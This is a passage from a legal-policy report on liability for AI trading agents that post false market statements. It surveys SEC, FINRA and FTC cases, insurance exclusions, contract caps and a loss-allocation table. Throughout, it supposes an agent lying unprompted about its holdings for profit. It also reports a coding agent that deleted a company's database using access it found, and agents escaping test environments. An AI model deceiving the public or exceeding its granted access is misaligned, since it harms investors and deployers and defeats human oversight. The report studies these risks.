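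When the market opened, orders with the switch set to "yes" started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and didn't retest the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg there too. Knight lost over $460 million.

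Knight did not intend this to happen, and the SEC did not have to show intent. It charged the firm under the market access rule, which requires brokers with access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to stop erroneous orders, among other things. Knight paid $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. The order calls the violations wilful, but under the definition in a footnote, Knight only had to know what it was doing, not that it was breaking a rule.

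The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive instead signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake he hadn't noticed, but still found a violation.

The simple controls that were missing included having a second technician check the servers and having software compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For the small company in the example, the equivalent would be comparing each of the agent's posts with the brokerage account. The market access rule doesn't require that, because it applies to brokers and covers orders. Under the rule, a broker that lets customers' agents trade through its exchange access has to screen their orders for duplicates and impossible sizes, but doesn't have to check what they post on X.

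According to the SEC's 2014 order, Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, deliberately used an algorithm it called Gravy to push the closing prices of thousands of stocks in its favour, by sending bursts of trades in the last two seconds of almost every trading day for six months. The SEC charged manipulation under Rule 10b-5, which required it to find scienter. Its evidence included e-mails in which employees described their effect on prices as "owning the game".

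A jury heard the case of Michael Coscia, a futures trader who hired a programmer in 2011 to write software that placed a small order he wanted filled on one side of the market and several large orders on the other. When he wanted to buy, the large orders were offers to sell. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, the small order was filled, and the software cancelled the large ones. It then did the reverse to sell at a higher price. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million in around ten weeks.

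Congress had banned this practice in 2010 as spoofing, which it defined as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Coscia argued that each of his orders was real, since anyone quick enough could have accepted it. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work like a decoy. On one exchange, about 36% of the small orders traded, compared with less than 0.1% of the large ones. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud and spoofing in 2015. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed the conviction in 2017.

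The case is useful to anyone suing over an AI agent because the jury inferred Coscia's intent from the design of his software, without needing evidence of what he was thinking during any particular trade. But Coscia had specified the deception himself. A prosecutor would have much less evidence of intent if Coscia had only told the software to maximise profit.

The 2017 case against Citadel Securities is closer to a false public statement. Citadel executed retail orders for other brokers and told them it either gave their customers the best price in its market data or tried to get that price on the market. Two of its algorithms sometimes did neither when Citadel's data feeds disagreed. FastFill filled the order at the worse price, and SmartProvide sent it to the market at a price that wouldn't immediately get the better one. The algorithms worked as designed, and the same description would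 have been harmless if Citadel had used different ones. The SEC charged only negligence, and Citadel paid $22.6 million.

Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment manager, paid $90 million in penalties in January 2025 over a weakness that let staff change the settings of its trading models without approval. Employees had noticed the problem by March 2019, but the firm didn't fix it until August 2023. By then one employee had altered more than a dozen models, which left some funds over $400 million better off than they would have been and others about $165 million worse off. The firm repaid the funds that were worse off. In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the employee, Jian Wu, with fraud, alleging that he had altered the models to increase his pay.

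Two Sigma paid even though, according to the government, Wu had deceived it too. A deployer that learns its agent can post about its holdings without any check, and doesn't fix this for four years, would be in a similar factual position. But the duties Two Sigma broke would apply to the deployer only if it was also an investment adviser.

### Robo-advisers

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers on the same day in December 2018. One was against Wealthfront, which offered tax-loss harvesting, in which software sells investments that have fallen so that the client can deduct the loss. The client can't deduct the loss if they buy the same investment again within 30 days, which is called a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales. It didn't, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the service.

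Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, published comparisons between its clients' returns and those of two competitors. Its own figures came from fewer than 4% of its accounts, which had done better than average, and it hadn't based the competitors' figures on their actual trading models.

Betterment also offered tax-loss harvesting and told clients that its software scanned their accounts every day. It later changed the software to scan some accounts every other day but didn't revise the description. Programming errors also stopped the software from harvesting losses for some clients. More than 25,000 accounts missed about $4 million in tax benefits between 2016 and 2019, and Betterment paid a $9 million penalty in 2023. As with "I am not selling", part of the problem was a statement that was true when the firm made it but later became false. The SEC could still hold Betterment responsible for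 it because an adviser must keep its clients correctly informed, whereas courts disagree about whether an ordinary speaker has to update such a statement.

Schwab's case comes closest of these cases to a false statement of interest. Its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's money in cash. Schwab said that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined these amounts, and advertised that the service had no advisory or hidden fees. But the cash went to Schwab's bank, which lent it and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid. Schwab's data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk. In 2022, three Schwab companies paid $187 million, including $52 million in profits and interest.

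Schwab's clients could see the cash in their portfolios but not the reason for it. Similarly, if a brokerage tuned its ready-made agent to favour a stock that the brokerage owned, customers would see the stock in their portfolios but not why the agent had chosen it. Schwab had to disclose its interest because it was an adviser, but Robinhood maintains that hosting agents is not financial advice. If a court agreed, a regulator would have to show that the agent or the brokerage had told customers a half-truth.

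### Firms that overstated their AI

Regulators call exaggerated claims about a firm's use of AI "AI washing". In March 2024, the SEC settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither could back up its claims. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

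Later cases involved more obvious lies. Rimar raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors for an AI-driven platform to trade shares and crypto, but it had no trading application, according to BCLP's *Artificial intelligence stays in the SEC's cross-hairs* (2024). The founder of Destiny Robotics raised $141,000 for a humanoid home assistant that the company could not realistically deliver on time.

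The chief executive of Kubient, which sold software to detect fake advertising traffic, invented test results for two customers and used them to raise about $33 million from investors. According to BCLP, an employee tried to warn the finance chief and the head of the audit committee that nobody had performed the tests. The SEC also charged both of them, alleging that they failed to investigate or to tell the auditors. A manager who ignores a follower's warning that the company's AI agent has posted something false probably runs a similar risk.

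In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but humans had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The SEC charged negligence and imposed no penalty, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him at the same time. Nate was supposed to complete purchases on any website with a single tap. They allege that Saniger raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were doing the work by hand.

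The SEC could settle with Presto on the basis of carelessness. Saniger's prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so it matters whether he was lying about the present or being optimistic about the future. He is accused of crediting software with work that people did. A deployer such as the small company would like to do the opposite and blame its software for a statement that people profited from.

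Newer frauds also use claims about AI to win investors' trust. In December 2025, the SEC sued several supposed crypto trading platforms and investment clubs over the loss of at least $14 million. The clubs had offered members investment tips supposedly generated by AI, then sent them to the fake platforms. The SEC's case did not depend on whether an AI had really written the tips.

### How much fault the authorities had to show

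| Case | Main charge | Fault required | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital (2013) | Market access rule | Inadequate controls | Firm, $12 million |
| Athena (2014) | Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | Firm, $1 million |
| Coscia (2015) | Commodities fraud and spoofing | Intent | Trader, three years in prison |
| Citadel Securities (2017) | Section 17(a)(2) | Negligence | Firm, $22.6 million |
| Wealthfront (2018) | Section 206(2) | Negligence | Firm, $250,000 |
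| Hedgeable (2018) | Section 206(2) | Negligence | Firm, $80,000 |
| Schwab (2022) | Section 206(2) | Negligence | Three Schwab companies, $187 million |
| Betterment (2023) | Section 206(2) | Negligence | Firm, $9 million |
| Delphia (2024) | Section 206(2) | Negligence | Firm, $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (2024) | Section 206(2) | Negligence | Firm, $175,000 |
| Rimar (2024) | Fraud under three statutes | Scienter for the most serious charge | Chief executive, about $464,000; a director, $60,000 |
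| Destiny Robotics (2024) | Securities Act fraud provisions | Scienter or negligence, depending on the provision | Founder, about $64,000 |
| Kubient (2024) | Fraud and lying to auditors | Scienter for the most serious charges | Chief executive, who also pleaded guilty to a crime; two others charged |
| Two Sigma (2025) | Section 206(2) and supervision duties | Negligence | Two affiliated firms, $90 million |
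| Presto (2025) | Section 17(a)(2) | Negligence | Firm, no penalty |
| Saniger (charged 2025) | Securities and wire fraud | Intent | Founder |

In ten of the sixteen cases, negligence or inadequate controls were enough to support the charges. Where the authorities had to show intent or scienter, they could generally point to a person who had built the deception or invented the facts. In those cases, someone had either used the software to deceive or lied about it.

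These numbers probably overstate how easily a regulator could win a case over an AI agent's post. A firm that settles will often accept a negligence charge because it hurts the firm's reputation less than a finding of scienter, and the SEC will often offer one to avoid a trial. Some of the ten firms may have acted knowingly. Because all ten settled, no judge had to decide whether the SEC's view of negligence was right.

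A firm or a human was held responsible in every case, which is unsurprising because the statutes apply only to persons. Agencies also don't usually announce that they dropped a case because they couldn't find a wallet's owner, so the public record leaves out cases in which nobody was held responsible.

Most of the low-fault charges apply only to regulated firms, which is a bigger problem for the reader who lost $2,000. Knight was a broker, and seven of the other nine were investment advisers. Only Section 17(a)(2), which the SEC used against Citadel and Presto, covers anyone who obtains money through a false statement in a sale of securities. It is therefore the only one of these charges that could apply to the small company, which has no duty to have good controls.

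Supervision duties have another limit. The SEC can sanction a broker or adviser for failing reasonably to supervise "another person" who breaks the securities laws, which covers Wu but not an AI agent. If a brokerage's AI agent lied unprompted and no employee had done anything wrong, the SEC would have to rely on rules that require adequate systems and procedures, as it did against Knight.

### Words that software composed

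None of the sixteen cases was based on a statement that an AI model wrote by itself. People wrote Wealthfront's claims about wash sales, Schwab's account of its cash and Citadel's description of its prices, and the software was involved only because it didn't behave as they described.

The nearest exception is the mislabeling of short sales in the Knight case. A broker sending an order to sell shares has to mark it "long" if the seller owns the shares, or "short" if the seller generally doesn't. During the 45 minutes, Knight's router sent many short sales marked "long", which the SEC charged as a separate violation. The firm was liable for its software's misstatement of its position to the market, even though no human had chosen or seen the label.

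The false label is much like the statement "I hold none", but it is a weak precedent. The rule on marking orders has no scienter requirement, and it specifies exactly which word brokers must use. Fixed code also produced the label, so nobody could argue about who had composed it. Still, the case suggests that the SEC sees nothing unusual in attributing an automated false statement to the firm whose system sent it.

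Cases about paid influencers are better precedents for posts that a firm didn't write or read. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires its members' communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and generally requires a senior employee to approve advertising in advance. In 2024 it fined the online brokerage M1 Finance $850,000 over influencers' promotional posts. M1 had let about 1,700 paid influencers write their own posts, some of which were misleading, and didn't review the posts or keep copies. In 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood $26 million for many failures, including inadequate supervision of paid influencers.

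An AI agent that promotes a brokerage from the brokerage's own account is in much the same position as those influencers. FINRA's 2024 guidance makes a firm responsible for its communications whether a human or an AI generated them. The guidance doesn't apply to the small company, or to most people who run agents that post about stocks, because they aren't FINRA members. A brokerage could also argue that a post from a customer's account isn't its communication, even if it supplied the agent. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how far the brokerage had helped to prepare the post or endorsed it.

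FINRA's guidance on agents themselves is still at an early stage. Its annual oversight report in December 2025 warned that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that firms can't reconstruct what happened. It suggested that firms limit what agents can do, have humans oversee them and keep records of their actions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that a senior FINRA official, Greg Ruppert, followed up in January by outlining how firms were starting to use agents and asked firms to share their approaches. These suggestions don't create new duties, but a firm that ignored them would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

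### The SEC in late 2026

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Of the 348, 235 were standalone cases, and many of the rest would have followed from earlier judgments or late filings. Robinhood's customers had opened over 150,000 agentic accounts by September. If one in a thousand of those accounts had an agent that also posted false statements about its holdings, the SEC would have had about 150 more cases to look into from a single broker.

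David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May, has said he doesn't measure success by the number of cases. Sidley's *New U.S. SEC Enforcement Director David Woodcock Signals Continued “Back to Basics”* reports that in his first public remarks in the job, he promised to focus on harm to investors and markets over technical violations. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC to Remain Active in Pursuing Advisor Cases* (2026) reports that he also told a conference the SEC would keep pursuing advisers over misleading descriptions of their strategies and undisclosed conflicts of interest. Betterment and Schwab would presumably still face charges today. Knight might too, since it moved the prices of dozens of stocks, but the SEC might not pursue an agent's false post that harmed nobody.

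*US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports on an interview about AI that Woodcock gave on October 30. He mostly discussed whether AI companies were telling investors enough about their risks. He also said that AI had made scams much easier and cheaper to produce, and that brokers needed processes to protect retail investors from them. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* similarly reports that he is looking for people who use AI to dupe social media users, and for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI.

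Both of those categories assume a human wrongdoer. If somebody at the small company had told the agent to write "I hold none", the case would fit the first category well. Woodcock doesn't seem to have discussed an agent that lies when nobody asked it to.

AI may make these cases easier to find. The SEC has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI). The law firm WilmerHale expects the office to spot anomalies sooner and lead to more frequent and better-targeted document requests. Software could find a pattern of buying, posting praise and selling if someone had linked the X account to the brokerage account. X's rule that automated accounts must name their operator would help make that link.

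Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, has been clearer than Woodcock about who is responsible. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps* quotes him as saying that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He was probably telling regulated firms that their existing duties still apply when they use AI. Read literally, his statement would mean strict liability, which Rule 10b-5 doesn't allow.

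### The letter from House Democrats

On June 23, 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' agents, seven Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Atkins to explain how the law applies to these agents. Their letter contains thirteen questions (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked what liability the developers of trading agents have, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer connects an outside agent. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on hallucinated or manipulated information, prompt injections or rumours on social media.

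In their letter, Foster and Sherman object to brokers' disclaimers that they don't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. They think these disclaimers leave it unclear who is responsible among brokers, developers and investors. They also urge the SEC to return to the issues behind a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which the SEC withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put their own interests ahead of investors'. A rule like that would have suited the Schwab case, and would cover a brokerage that tuned its agent to recommend the brokerage's own holdings.

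The letter covers trading thoroughly, but none of its questions deals with what agents say in public. Its questions about rumours cover only whether they might mislead an agent, not whether an agent might start one. The letter is meant to protect the agents' users, and the reader who bought at $6.50 wasn't a user.

The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports no public reply as of August 13. A private reply is possible, but it wouldn't help brokers or customers learn what their duties are.

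### The FTC and the White House

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as promising at a Reuters event on September 25 to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he has the job. In his view, a tool that carries out an instruction isn't itself the problem. He added that when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed someone's instructions.

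Zweifel-Keegan concludes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and the incidents in which agents got out of their test environments.

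Ferguson is surely right that a company can't avoid responsibility by describing its software as a disobedient employee. His claim about audit trails is harder to accept as a general rule. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, that deleted the firm's main database in about nine seconds in April. Nobody had told it to, and it had explicit safety rules. It could delete the data only because it had found a digital key with permission to do so and the system didn't ask for confirmation. The company's choices about access explain the damage better than its instructions do. The same is true of the small company that gave its agent both a brokerage account and an X account, even if it never told the agent to lie.

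Ferguson also takes a narrow view of when AI providers are liable for what their customers do. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. He thought that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer plans something illegal. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI "robot lawyer" could do. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider shift in the agency's focus towards false claims that companies make about their own AI products.

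On this view, the FTC would usually not act against a developer whose model wrote "I hold none" unless the developer had some warning about the customer. The deployer would be the obvious target. Brinsa points out that no statute, rule or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks.

The White House has shown no sign of wanting new rules for agents' statements. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to further another crime. That priority would cover someone whose agent stole a company's unpublished earnings and traded on them, but not someone whose agent only lied about a stock, even though wire fraud, one of the crimes the order lists, could cover that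 lie if a human intended it.

The hacking laws that the order relies on have the same problem with intent as Rule 10b-5. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified at a Senate hearing around the start of October that these laws aren't well equipped to deal with autonomous agents.

By October, the Trump administration preferred to rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubted whether existing US law covers agents that act on their own, and that Congress was drafting bills. Lawsuits would work better for a hacked company with a large, provable loss than for a few hundred people who each lost $2,000 on a stock and would have to prove what someone at the small company was thinking.

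## How the loss is divided among user, deployer and developer

If a court orders the small company to pay the reader $2,000, the company might recover some of that money from the developer or an insurer. If the developer settles with the reader instead, it may have a contract that lets it bill the company. If the reader can't prove a case against anyone, the reader bears the whole loss.

### Terms of service, caps and indemnities

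In November 2026 Citi, one of the largest US banks, changed its online terms to deal with customers' AI agents. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), a customer is "solely responsible for all instructions" that an outside agent gives the bank on the customer's behalf. Citi treats those instructions as authorised even if they "exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" from the customer, and it has no obligation to check. If a customer asks an agent to pay a $100 bill and the agent sends $10,000, these terms put the loss on the customer. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citi made a similar change to its general user agreement.

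*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi had already said in October that it doesn't let outside agents log in or carry out transactions. The new terms therefore mainly matter for agents that get in anyway. Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorise, and JPMorgan Chase plans to block them. Liability may not be the banks' only concern, since Albu notes that they have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

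A bank can't always enforce such terms. US law limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, though not most wire transfers, and consumers can't sign that protection away. But the law treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, and it is unclear whether software counts as a "person" here.

Citi's terms cover transfers, not posts, but a brokerage that supplies ready-made agents could use the same wording for posts. A customer who had told the agent never to discuss stocks would still bear the loss if it posted a false statement about one. Robinhood's terms already put the risk of an agent's orders on the customer. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, reads Anthropic's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for what Claude does when it acts for them.

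Software suppliers also usually cap what they owe a business customer, often at the fees it paid over the previous year. If the small company pays its developer $20 a month, such a cap would limit its recovery to $240, however much the agent's false post cost it. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, so the company might recover nothing.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal bill. The indemnities that large AI developers offer business customers mainly cover copyright claims, so they don't help with a claim over a false post about a stock. Customers often have to indemnify the developer against claims that arise from how they use the product, so if the reader sued the developer, the small company could have to pay the developer's lawyers.

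These promises are least reliable in fraud cases. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), an underwriter had sold shares using a document it knew was misleading. The company that issued the shares had agreed to indemnify it, but the Second Circuit refused to enforce the agreement, because an underwriter that can pass on the cost of its fraud has less reason to avoid committing it. The small company would face the same objection. It would be liable under Rule 10b-5 only if it had acted with scienter, and a court that has found scienter is unlikely to make the developer cover the loss.

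### Product liability

Someone injured by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer without a contract. Product liability therefore seems at first to offer a promising claim against the developer for the reader of "I hold none", who has no contract with it.

In most of the United States, though, product liability covers injuries and damage to other property, not purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves, and the companies that chartered the ships sought repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court rejected their product liability claim because a buyer can negotiate a warranty to cover financial losses, and because without some limit a manufacturer could owe money to everyone whose business had suffered. The point about warranties doesn't apply here, since the reader of a post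 never had a chance to negotiate one. The concern about unlimited liability still applies, since anybody on X can read the post.

Courts have also hesitated to treat information as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom guide by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An AI agent that trades is probably more like a chart, but its post about a stock looks more like the guide.

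The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in some respects. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court assessing whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

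The directive does not help an investor who lost money on a false post. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work, and its preamble rules out claims for purely economic loss. A consumer might have a claim for lost data if an agent deleted the file that held their only key to a crypto wallet, but the directive would not apply if the agent's post persuaded them to buy a worthless token.

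The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have let courts hearing claims under national law presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. These could have included claims for financial loss where national law allows them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European investors now depend on national rules, which vary a good deal. French law generally compensates financial loss caused by someone's fault. German negligence law usually doesn't, unless the defendant broke a statute meant to protect people like the claimant.

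### What California's AB 316 changes

AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, which matters when the small company and the developer blame each other. The developer can't use that defence if the company sues it, and the company can't use it against the reader.

The statute doesn't affect other defences, so a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The developer could argue that the company should have checked the brokerage account, and the company could argue that the developer sold it a model that produces false statements.

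AB 316 also does little for a claim under Rule 10b-5, because a state can't remove a defence to a federal claim. Even if it could, a company that denies scienter is denying that anyone there knew about the lie, which the plaintiff has to prove, rather than blaming the AI. AB 316 is more useful in a state-law negligence claim, where a jury might otherwise have accepted that the agent's independence meant no one was liable.

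### Anthropic's warning to its investors

Anthropic had to describe these risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary document that it may still change, on October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks. One is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

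Anthropic was more specific about liability in the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. It warned that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents, and that "these autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm" (Reuters, *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company*, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic doubts whether the liability caps in its contracts will be "enforceable or adequate". The company also considers it unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when, if ever, they legally bind whoever deployed the agent.

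That last doubt seems to conflict with Stern and Greenwood's view that AI agents can clearly form contracts for their users, but both may be right. A user who tells an agent to buy a printer has little to dispute if it buys one, but will say it went beyond its instructions if it buys 400.

Companies write risk factors broadly because investors can sue over a material risk that a registration statement leaves out, so Anthropic's warnings don't show that it expects to lose lawsuits over its agents. But they make it harder for Anthropic to claim later that it never imagined an agent could cause harm on its own. A plaintiff could use the warnings to argue negligence. They would help much less under Rule 10b-5, because knowing that agents sometimes misbehave isn't the same as knowing that a particular post is false.

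### Whether developers should bear more of the cost

The main argument for making developers pay is that they decide how their models behave. A small company that deploys a model can't retrain it to stop lying to raise profits, and may not discover the tendency until after the damage. The developer can test for it once on behalf of every customer, and it hears about failures from all of them.

A developer can also spread the cost by raising its prices. Suppose that one in a thousand of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts produced a false post, and that each post cost one reader $2,000. The total would be $300,000, or $2 per account. But if each post cost 300 readers $2,000 each, the total would be $90 million, or $600 per account, and many customers would stop using agents. So whether a developer can spread the cost depends heavily on how many people read and believe the posts.

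The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, a Senate bill, would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to the bill by arguing against developer liability. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

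Cato's main argument is that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A securities firm already has a compliance department. Even an individual can pay a lawyer to review one specific plan, which costs less than a developer's programme to anticipate every securities violation anybody might commit with a chatbot. Cato also expects plaintiffs to pursue rich developers instead of the users who broke the law, and quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's warning that "full liability" for every kind of output would probably bankrupt AI providers. It concedes that courts would save money if the law always made the developer the defendant.

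The bill excused developers who took reasonable steps, so Cowen's warning is about a harsher rule. Gensler, however, read the bill as imposing strict liability, and Cato objects that it would treat developers as having a guilty state of mind they may not have had. Still, a rule with a defence for reasonable precautions is unlikely to bankrupt a careful developer.

The argument about the cheapest precaution holds up better, but its answer depends on why the post was false. If somebody at the small company ordered the lie, the company could have prevented it at no cost. If a crash erased the agent's record of the purchase, whoever connected the agent to the brokerage account could have cheaply added a check against that account. But if the agent lied unprompted to make more money, the developer may be best placed to fix it, since otherwise thousands of customers would each have to discover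 the problem and build their own safeguards. Cato mostly considers a user who asks for something illegal.

Developers also object that they can't see what their customers do. This is true when customers download a model's weights and run it privately, but only partly true when the model runs on the developer's own servers, which process every instruction and draft post. If the agent had checked the brokerage account before it wrote "I hold none", those servers would have processed both the record of the 40,000 shares and the denial. Customers may not want the developer to read that text, however.

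FTC chair Andrew Ferguso​n usually holds whoever instructs an agent responsible, but he is less sure when the result is unexpected. According to the Free Press Journal, he asked in September whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. Blycha and colleagues are more inclined to hold such a user responsible. They argue that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it came about, and that published incidents have put deployers on notice. By the same logic, developers are on notice too, and they know more about the incidents.

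Courts are starting to consider suppliers' responsibility directly. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the job applicant in *Mobley v. Workday* argue that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' legal agent. That reasoning would apply more easily to a brokerage that runs a ready-made agent for its customers than to a developer that only supplies the model. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, will test whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. It concerns hacking and OpenAI's statements about safety, so a win for the state wouldn't establish that developers owe anything to investors.

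### Insurance

A deployer could try to pass the cost to an insurer, but insurers have been narrowing their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The exclusions make little difference to a false post about a stock, because general liability policies cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, not trading losses.

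The small company would more likely turn to its directors' and officers' policy or its professional liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for both that removes cover for almost any claim connected with the use or development of AI. Even without that exclusion, professional liability insurance covers services to clients, and the company was trading for itself. A directors' and officers' policy might pay for lawyers, but it normally excludes deliberate fraud once a court has found it. Many courts also refuse to let a defendant insure against having to return wrongful gains, so the $60,000 profit is probably uninsurable.

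Some insurers do sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These products mainly pay when a model performs worse than promised. The small company's agent did what the company wanted and made a profit, so its lie might not count as poor performance.

Blycha and colleagues warn that many deployers would stop using agents if they faced strict liability before they could manage and insure the risk. That would be a real loss for firms whose agents only book deliveries, but it is less troubling for firms that want their agents to promote stocks the firms are about to sell.

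### Dividing the $2,000

We assume that the reader proves the whole $2,000 loss, that the small company is the maker of the post, and that the developer's liability to the company is capped at $240.

If somebody at the company wrote "say we don't own it" into the agent's instructions, the company pays the full $2,000. The developer broke no promise, and neither an indemnity nor an insurance policy is likely to cover deliberate fraud.

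Now suppose nobody ordered the lie, but followers had complained about an earlier false post and the company ignored them. The developer had promised that the agent would check the account before posting, and knew the check often failed. A jury finds the company reckless and assigns 60% of the responsibility to it and 40% to the developer.

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, a defendant who didn't actually know the statement was false generally pays only its own share of the loss, here $1,200. The jury must consider everyone who contributed to the loss, which arguably includes a developer the reader couldn't have sued under Rule 10b-5. If so, nobody pays the reader the other $800. The company could then sue the developer for breaking its promise and recover up to $240, although a court might refuse to allow this, as the court did in *Globus*.

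If nobody had complained and the company was merely careless, the reader has no claim under Rule 10b-5.

| What happened | Reader bears | Company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ordered the lie | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| The company ignored a complaint, and the developer's check failed | $800 | $960 | $240 at most |
| The company was only careless | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |

State law could shift some of the loss in the last row back to the company if the reader can show that the company sold the shares or owed the reader a duty of care.

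The table also leaves out the company's $60,000 profit, which would cover one reader's claim but not 300. Everyone who bought at the inflated price can have a claim, not just those who bought the company's own shares. On the second set of facts, the company would owe 300 such readers $360,000, six times its profit, and could still recover no more than $240 from the developer.

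## What rules for AI agents' market statements could require

When the small company was merely careless, current US law usually leaves the reader with the whole $2,000 loss. New rules could make a false "I hold none" harder to publish, or make it easier to find and sue whoever was behind it. Most existing proposals address payments, contracts or hacking, so they need some adapting to cover a post about a stock.

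Five requirements could apply to the post itself:

| Requirement | Which falsehoods it prevents | What it does about the rest | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
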